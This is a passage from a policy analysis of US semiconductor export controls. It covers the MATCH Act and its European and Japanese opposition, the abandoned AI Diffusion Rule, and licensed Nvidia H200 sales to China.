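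John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, draws the opposite conclusion. He told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing will use the imported machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market. The rise in the local share is consistent with both arguments, because China was subsidising its toolmakers before the allies imposed their 2023 controls. Local suppliers have made the least progress in lithography, where a ban would do the most damage. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* found no confirmation that any factory uses the immersion machine made by the Chinese company SMEE in production.

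### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the gaps between American and allied rules. The bill reached the House on 2 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

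Under the bill, officials would first list the machines that China cannot make in large numbers at comparable quality, along with the Chinese plants to cut off. They would then ask the Netherlands, Japan and any other supplier country to control exports of the listed machines to anyone in China, and of nearly all equipment, parts and servicing to the listed plants. If an ally did not act in time, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to its exports.

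The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) differs on several points from the version that the House committee considered, the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
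| American controls follow if | officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm security | officials cannot certify that all allies have matched |
| Servicing listed plants | licence, with a policy of refusal | licence |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

The House version gives allies more time but makes it harder for American officials to avoid acting. It drops the explicit policy of refusing servicing applications, although one of its reporting clauses implies that officials would still judge them by the strict standard they use for sales.

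Under the fallback, both versions would lower the threshold for American content to zero and cover foreign machines made with American technology or containing chips made with it. Officials could restrict essential components instead of the finished machine. One example in the House text is DUV light sources, which ASML gets from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

An ally could end the American controls on its exports by adopting equivalent ones. If it later weakened them, the United States would have 60 days to restore its own. The House version would also count lenient licensing as weakening, so an ally could not satisfy it by passing a strict law and then approving every sale. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of the South Korean memory makers.

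### The sponsors' case

Supporters want the same rules for American and allied companies. The Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* argues that the bill would level the playing field and that uniform controls serve the security of all the allies. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that DUV lithography is the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. It expects that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

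The bill also names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong as targets. Existing rules often depend on what a plant produces. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the sponsors fear that these companies buy machines for older plants and later move them to advanced ones. Covering the whole company would prevent this, but would also affect chips with no connection to AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

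Writing the controls into law would also make it harder for Washington to trade them away after its allies had matched them. ChinaTalk points out that under the bill, no president acting alone could remove them.

### Objections from Europe, Japan and China

The Dutch government objects above all to another country deciding what Dutch companies may export. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). His government prefers to judge licences case by case. He had raised his objections with the US commerce secretary and members of Congress in June, Sterling and Alper reported for Reuters in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

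At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. Germany has its own industry to protect, because Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines and Trumpf supplies lasers. Zeiss warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them on one another, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

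Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". This may well be true of the machines that Europe restricts, but the sponsors mainly object to sales and servicing that Dutch and Japanese rules allow, including for machines that SMIC uses to make AI chips.

Estimates of the damage to ASML vary. JPMorgan estimates that the controls could reduce the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent. Dassen warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. Servicing in China brought in only about 4 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, so his revenue figure presumably includes lost sales of machines that customers would not buy without maintenance.

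The aktiencheck.de article suggests that ASML could sell some of the freed production capacity to other customers, because it expects more demand in 2027 and 2028 than it can meet. That would reduce the loss, but only if those customers want DUV machines. According to ASML's annual report, demand for its DUV machines outside China was slightly weaker than expected in 2025.

Japanese officials and companies are also worried but have said less in public. They hope lobbying will remove the harshest provisions, according to Digi24. Japan's relative silence does not mean it has less to lose, since Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does.

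European critics call the bill a double standard as well, because Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China.

China protested against the Dutch controls of 2023. Under decrees it issued in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could then be unable to obey both American and Chinese law. IO+ also expects Beijing to restrict exports of critical raw materials if the bill passes. These threats make joining riskier for the Netherlands and Japan, but they may also make it politically easier for both governments to say they were forced.

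### Where the bill stands

The sponsors want to attach the MATCH Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 12 November three House committee chairmen publicly called for this. Sjoerdsma told parliament later that month that linking the two made the act much more likely to be adopted, and that his first priority was to undo the link.

That effort seems to have failed. On 4 December, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval they needed the day before. Negotiators softened the servicing provision so that companies would need American permission to maintain restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

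Leaders had not yet published the text. Digi24 reported a deadline of 150 days for allies, while the Hindustan Times reported eight months. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill and the president must sign it. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Fakti's *EU opposes US over chip exports*. European officials who complained to the White House were told that the bill was Congress's idea. Some in the industry hope that Trump would enforce it lightly.

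### Does the threat hold the allies or wear them out?

American pressure has worked in this industry before. The Dutch government blocked the EUV sale in 2019, and in 2024 it adopted a control that Washington had already imposed on Dutch machines. If the MATCH Act becomes law, the Netherlands and Japan will probably adopt similar controls before the deadline. They would lose the sales either way, but with their own controls they would at least decide which licences to grant.

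The threat is also easier to believe than Reagan's in the 1982 pipeline dispute, when the penalties fell largely on American subsidiaries and licensees. American toolmakers would lose some sales under the MATCH Act, since it widens the controls on them too. But they already face stricter rules than their rivals, and they would benefit if ASML and Tokyo Electron had to follow the same ones. A powerful American industry therefore has reasons to insist on the threat, which makes it credible in Barrett's sense.

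The commenters of 2022 identified the main long-term danger, that foreign companies might replace American parts to escape American law. A zero threshold makes escape harder than a 25 percent threshold does, because a company has to remove all its American content instead of using somewhat less. ASML could not do that soon, since its light sources come from California. But a zero threshold would also give ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron a stronger reason to try. If any of them succeeded, Washington could not make the same threat again.

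Pressure is also better at getting governments to adopt controls than at getting them to put effort into carrying them out. Controls on machines require governments to investigate their own exporters, share what they learn and add new equipment as the technology changes. In the Toshiba case, Japan had accepted the rule but took its company's word until Washington produced more evidence. The MATCH Act would let American officials punish lenient licensing by an allied government, but they would often depend on that government for evidence of it.

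The Senate text describes an agreement with allies, helped by "positive incentives", as the most sustainable way to align controls. But the only incentive it includes is relief from the American controls, and officials would merely assess what others might work. The United States has yet to fully carry out the cuts to steel and aluminium tariffs that it agreed with the EU in 2025, and offering to do so would give European governments something in return for ASML's lost sales.

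Without such an offer, the allies would probably comply and do little more. Under the House version, they might also wait for the act to expire after five years. Chinese companies with three years' worth of stockpiled machines could wait for much of that time too.

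## The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licensing system that was never enforced

Controls on chipmaking machines need the agreement of three governments, but the outgoing Biden administration acted alone in January 2025 when it tried to set terms for every country's access to the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the US government's official gazette on 15 January, five days before Donald Trump returned to office. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody ever had to follow its main requirements.

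### A licence for every destination

Earlier American controls targeted destinations the US considered dangerous. Exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to China since 2022, and to a longer list of countries, including the Gulf states, since 2023. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts that list at about 40 countries. The Diffusion Rule also took quantity into account, because BIS reasoned that training the most capable models takes very large clusters of chips, so a country that could safely receive a thousand chips might not be a safe place for a hundred thousand. The rule therefore required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement according to the destination.

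Eighteen partners were exempt: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU. BIS chose places whose governments already had measures against diversion and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Buyers there only had to certify once that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. BIS kept its policy of refusing licenses for China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries.

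Every other country fell into a middle group, where the limits depended on the buyer. The table gives these limits in Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about 15,800 TPP each.

| Route for a buyer in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to one country, 2025–2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
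| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The last two rows describe "national" authorisations. A company from any country outside the arms-embargoed group could apply for one if it met BIS's security standards. BIS set the limits so that an approved company's cluster would be about a year behind what the most advanced models required. An approved company's chips did not count against the country's cap, and several approved companies could operate in one country. A single approved Indian company could have held more than six times India's national cap by 2027. The caps mainly limited companies without this approval.

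Companies from the United States and the partner countries could apply for a "universal" authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. They had to meet the security standards, keep at least 75 percent of their controlled computing power in the United States and partner countries, and put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud provider with a million identical chips could have put 250,000 of them in the middle group, but at most 70,000 in each country, so it would have needed sites in at least four countries to reach that total.

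The rule also applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS planned to refuse most licences outside the partner group. The rule exempted models with published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one, which nobody would have a reason to steal.

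### What each group stood to gain

The partners gained almost nothing that they did not already have.

| Group | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 partners | No licence | No licence, after a certification |
| Middle group, previously unrestricted (India, Poland) | No licence | Licence above small orders, with a cap |
| Middle group, previously restricted (UAE, Saudi Arabia) | Licence | Licence, with approval expected up to a published cap |
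| Arms-embargoed countries | Refusal | Refusal |

Their advantage was relative, because foreign competitors would face limits that their own companies did not. India and Poland could only lose access, though they could regain some of it if their companies met the security standards or their governments gave assurances. The Gulf states could gain, because a published quota is easier to plan around than individual licence decisions. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), while both companies waited for licences.

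The arrangement resembled the club that Heim and colleagues suggest, but BIS chose members for what they had already done, and the rule described no way for other countries to join the partner group. The only reward it offered a middle-group government for doing more was the doubled cap. BIS's list of countries that had earned it, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), was empty in January 2025, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows it still empty in July. This is weak evidence that the offer was ineffective, because governments had less than four months to respond before BIS abandoned the rule.

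### The case for caps

BIS feared that large-scale computing would move to places with little supervision. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. When Washington required licences for exports to one region, smugglers moved to another. According to Carnegie, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after BIS restricted the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, and further controls would probably push it on to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. A worldwide licensing requirement leaves smugglers no uncontrolled country to move to. In the ten-state example, this is equivalent to the chip supplier imposing the rules on all ten states at once.

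Carnegie warned that without limits, lawful data centre projects would also go to countries that offer generous subsidies, flexible rules and low wages but do not share American interests. BIS wanted the largest training clusters to stay where the risk of theft or misuse was low. It also argued that delaying the spread of each generation of models would give governments time to understand it and developers time to build safeguards. Meanwhile, people everywhere could still use the best models over the internet, because the rule did not restrict such use.

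Conditions on American cloud companies would have covered a good part of the foreign market. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of them, representing 48 percent of the total investment value. These figures are rough because they come from public announcements up to 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. BIS could reach non-American operators only when they bought chips.

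The small-order exemption could have let a country exceed its cap. BIS planned to count only licensed chips against the cap, so thirty companies that each bought the full licence-free allowance would together have acquired 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the three-year national cap. Carnegie worried that a buyer could set up shell companies to do this and proposed cutting the allowance to about 300 chips.

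### Objections from governments and companies

India, Israel and other countries complained about their exclusion from the favoured group. The omissions were hard to explain on security grounds. Carnegie judged the risk of smuggling from Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland to be low, but all four were in the middle group. That group included 17 of the EU's 27 members.

The European Commission objected that the rule would split the single market, in which goods and companies are supposed to move freely between member states. The exemption did not cover a buyer whose parent company was based outside the partner group, so a Polish cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt would have needed a licence for chips that a German competitor could buy without one.

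The caps would have been a small burden for most countries. Carnegie points out that most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 such chips, though it expected India to reach the limit quickly because of its size. The ranking of countries probably caused more resentment than the caps did. BIS also set no caps beyond 2027 and would decide later ones itself, so a government hoping to attract a data-centre industry could not promise investors that they would be able to expand.

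Nvidia was the rule's most prominent corporate opponent, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that several large American technology companies said the restrictions would hold back American business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies supported the rule. Commercial interests may explain some of this division, since a cap on foreign buyers reduces a chip seller's sales, while a developer that trains its models in the United States might welcome limits on foreign rivals.

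Cloud providers had a more mixed position. Universal authorisation would have spared them a separate application for every foreign site, but the 7 percent limit restricted where they could build. Carnegie favoured country tiers but agreed with the companies about this limit, because it thought the security standards and the 25 percent limit already achieved most of its purpose. Oracle preferred to "flood the zone" by exporting with few restrictions.

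The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued more broadly in its comments to BIS that American developers stay ahead by spreading their models widely, because they learn from how people around the world use them. That is a better argument against limits on access to models than against limits on chips. The rule did not restrict online access to models, so developers could have kept collecting usage data from countries where they could not build their largest data centres.

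### Abandoned two days early

On 8 May 2025 David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, wrote that the rule "must go", as CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) recounts. Five days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement officials to ignore it. The bureau cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status", and promised a replacement.

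In April, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's security aims but acknowledged that its complexity worried foreign partners. It urged officials to revise the rule to suit what they could enforce, and warned that even a short pause could let buyers stockpile and smuggle chips.

BIS went back to enforcing its pre-2025 licence requirements. This reopened a gap in cloud services, because the Diffusion Rule had treated certain services for Chinese AI developers as unlicensed exports of model weights. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) compares the decision to throwing out a faulty toaster that still makes toast before buying a new one.

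### Separate deals with the Gulf

The announcement coincided with Trump's trip to the Middle East, where American companies were seeking AI investments. That month the United States and the UAE signed an AI cooperation framework. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), the UAE committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure in return for access to chips. During the same trip, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, agreed to buy Nvidia chips.

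In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) took the UAE off two lists of countries of concern, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons, and moved it to Country Group A:5, which gets much easier terms. Advanced chips sent to the UAE still require a licence unless the recipient is approved. The approved recipients are UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Mondaq, *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, 2026). The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts before then (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, 2026). After it expires, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again.

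These terms are better than anything the Diffusion Rule offered the UAE. Approved recipients need no licence and face no numerical cap. The UAE promised to prevent diversion, which the earlier rule would also have required, but the matching investment does nothing to reduce that risk. Because approvals are short, Washington can withdraw the benefit, although it could not take back chips already delivered.

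If the UAE can get better terms by negotiating alone, other governments have less reason to accept a general offer. Governments without money to invest or a military partnership are at a disadvantage in such negotiations. Carnegie warned in May 2025 that the State and Commerce departments lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of bilateral agreements, and would either allow chip exports in return for too little or unintentionally delay them.

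### The missing replacement

The promised new rule took much longer than the deals. In early 2026 the Commerce Department had a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide. It withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an official called the discussions preliminary.

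The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books until November 2026, when BIS rescinded it in the same regulation that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. According to that regulation, the old rule "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that abandoning the rule left the underlying legal powers intact, chiefly those in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so a later administration could issue a similar rule.

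### Design, unilateral origin or a new government?

The change of government is the best explanation for the timing. Biden's officials published the rule a week before leaving office and set a compliance date four months later, which left the decision on enforcing it to people who had no part in writing it. Its opponents did not have to win in court or persuade Congress. But the new administration cannot have been united against worldwide licensing, since its Commerce Department drafted a version of it less than a year later. The administration did not publicly explain why it withdrew that draft, so the withdrawal could reflect the same objections from industry and allies or a dispute among officials.

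Most of the design faults were easy to correct. Carnegie's proposed fixes included adding the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, raising India's cap, dropping the 7 percent limit and telling governments that they could move up a tier. The comment period ran until 15 May, and the administration could have amended these details if it had objected only to them. Instead, its officials scrapped the rule with nothing ready to replace it. The design mattered mainly because it gave them a good argument for doing so and antagonised friendly governments for little gain in security.

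American export controls can last even when the United States acts alone. It imposed the 2022 controls on China's chip industry by itself, and they survived the change of government. But their costs fell mostly on China and a fairly small group of suppliers, while the Diffusion Rule imposed new limits on many friendly countries and some of America's most valuable companies.

The partners had no stake in the rule either, because they had given up nothing to get their exemption and kept their access to chips after the repeal. The rule's foreign critics therefore had more at stake than its foreign beneficiaries. If Washington had negotiated the tiers, some governments might have changed their own laws to qualify and would have had reason to protest the repeal.

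The evidence is weakest on how countries would have behaved under the caps, since it would have taken a few years of enforcement to find out. Governments in the middle group might have offered assurances to double their allocation, held out for private deals as the UAE did, or encouraged their companies to buy Chinese chips.

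## Licensed chip sales to China: when the leading state loosens its own rules

In April 2025, a month before it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration tightened limits on chip sales to China. But by December it had offered Chinese companies a better chip than the one it had restricted. A few months later, members of Congress proposed to force the Netherlands and Japan to sell less to China.

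### The H20: restricted, released and refused

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, limiting its performance to comply with earlier US restrictions. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock and supplies it no longer needed.

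In July the White House let sales resume. Weeks later Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licences, a deal Egypt Independent calls an unprecedented quid pro quo. Nvidia warned investors that such an arrangement could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay, according to Capital Brief (2025).

Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia stopped production and that about 700,000 chips meant for China sat idle. By November 2025 Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from a peak of 95 percent to almost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

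### The H200 and the 25 percent charge

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell series, but far more powerful than the H20.

The policy took effect on 15 January 2026 through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Until then, officials reviewed applications to export such chips to China with a presumption of denial. They now review applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is more than four times the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in 2023.

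The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff, which according to the law firm Baker McKenzie applies to advanced chips that are made abroad and pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the looser licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, and officials would still presume refusal for a direct shipment from Taiwan. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, pay the tariff and re-export them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a charge on entry is probably easier to defend in court than a share of export revenue.

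### What an exporter must promise

The rule caps the total processing power of each chip model sent to China and Macau at 50 percent of what customers in the United States have received since the model went on sale. If American customers had received 2 million H200s, Nvidia could send up to 1 million to China and Macau. The limit is generous for a chip that has sold well in the United States, but it will stop growing as American buyers move to newer models. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

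An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment there before export, but it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, but the tests do not show who will use them.

BIS relies largely on the Chinese buyer to keep prohibited users, such as the Chinese military, from using the chips remotely. The buyer must describe how it will do this and how it will screen its customers. The exporter passes this description to BIS with a list of the intended remote users that are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. If the buyer runs a cloud service, it must not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.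 Alibaba runs a cloud business and has released many models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed chips.

These checks resemble those the Commerce Department proposed for American cloud providers in 2024, except that a Chinese company would carry them out. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but American officials would struggle to inspect a data centre in China without Beijing's help. BIS also seems to have modest expectations, since it predicted 100 more applications a year and only 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application.

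BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could therefore apply for H200s on better terms for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

### Approved in Washington, held up in Hong Kong

In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868. The table combines the figures for individual buyers from *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) and *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

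| Buyer | Nvidia and AMD chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 |
| Didi | about 100,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Other buyers | about 358,000 |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some chip buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

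The total is large by the standards of the abandoned Diffusion Rule, which set a basic cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years for a middle-group country such as India. In six months BIS approved more than 17 times that number of chips for China. The counts are comparable because the H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100.

Few of the licensed chips arrived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by May. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China, about 2 percent of its revenue. But CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000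 each.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, but Nvidia was under pressure over its previous chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent and may have wanted to reassure regulators. The halt also cost it little revenue. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already refused most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

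### The case for selling

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long made the commercial version of this argument, that developers write software for the chips they have, so a ban pushes Chinese developers to learn Huawei's chips. Their purchases then pay for better Huawei chips, which could eventually compete with Nvidia's elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials seem to have concluded that selling an older chip could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead.

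Beijing's behaviour suggests it takes the argument seriously. Chinese companies badly wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Officials would have little reason to hold back 600,000 chips at such prices unless they expected imports to hurt domestic chipmakers or make China too dependent on foreign chips.

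The same behaviour makes the policy hard to carry out, because China can decide how many American chips it accepts and for what purpose. CNA cites a July report that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000, and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. Chinese developers would then get American chips for training, where domestic chips are weakest, and Huawei would keep much of the remaining market.

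Chinese developers also seem to have kept using Nvidia's chips despite few licensed sales. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting they were trained on banned Blackwell chips. Chinese developers probably depend heavily on Nvidia's software, which supports Huang's view of the software's value but weakens his claim that controls quickly drive customers away.

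Another argument for the sales is that they pay for American research. That argument was stronger in early 2025, when the H20 brought in a tenth of Nvidia's revenue. At 2 percent of revenue, Chinese sales add little to the research budget, and Nvidia has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill. The government would also collect little, since a 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise at most about $600 million in the quarter. Chinese sales would matter more to Nvidia if demand elsewhere weakened.

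### Direct help and a harder request to allies

The most obvious objection is that the chips help a rival train better models. The H200 can do things that Chinese alternatives cannot yet match. Each one performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the 600,000 in Hong Kong could in principle complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (600,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 167,000 seconds, or about 46 hours.

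Nobody would train a model this way, since the chips would go to several companies and would never all run at full speed. But 10²⁶ operations was the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, so the stockpile could make a difference.

Mast told a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. The expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead but all warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). After a classified briefing in April, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that controls on chips and chipmaking machines had strengthened America's advantage. Outsiders cannot check the briefing, and Mast had already made up his mind before it. The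 price of H200 servers is better evidence that chips are scarce in China, although Beijing's import limits contribute to the shortage.

The sales also make it harder to ask allies for restraint. There is a case for selling chips while withholding the machines that make them. A lithography machine produces new chips for years, and China stays dependent on imports if it cannot make good chips itself. But this strategy distributes the costs unevenly. An American company makes the sale and the American government takes a quarter of the price, while the Dutch company ASML is supposed to sell less to China.

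Reagan's grain sales created a similar problem during the pipeline dispute, and European critics of the MATCH Act already complain of a double standard. American officials can reply that Nvidia has lost nearly all of a market it once dominated, a larger loss than any Dutch or Japanese toolmaker has taken. The H200 decision has probably reduced allies' goodwill toward Washington, but neither the Netherlands nor Japan seems to have relaxed its controls in response so far.

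### Nvidia and two defence bills

Congress tried to limit the sales before Trump announced them. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill.

Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support. According to Eastland, Banks later told Huang at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. On 7 December congressional leaders published a final defence bill without the measure, and Trump announced the H200 sales the next day. BIS's January rule included a promise to put American orders first, but the administration can change a regulation without asking Congress.

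Olson's theory helps explain the result. A ban on sales costs a few chip companies a great deal, so each has a strong reason to lobby, while any security gain is spread across the whole country.

As introduced, Mast's AI Overwatch Act would require licences for advanced chips going to China and other countries of concern, and give Congress advance notice of approvals, as it gets for major arms sales. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post criticising the bill for limiting the president's authority, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January, according to Roll Call (2026), and the Senate included a version in its defence bill in July.

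Politico reported that Nvidia and AMD asked the administration in September to get the chip provisions dropped, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They also sought changes to the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad be tracked by location or through inventory checks. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, days before Huang was due to testify, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that can locate its chips for American audits.

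This time the lobbying seems to have failed. Eastland reported on 4 December that the deal putting the MATCH Act in the defence bill also covers the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, with minimal changes. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill. Trump had not endorsed the measures by early November, though the White House had contributed provisions on Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

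The controversy around Huang and the Democrats' victory in the November elections clearly helped the sponsors, but the committee vote in January had already shown broad support. The GAIN AI Act had also passed the Senate, but it was dropped in the final negotiations. In 2026 the final negotiations took place when Nvidia was least able to influence them.

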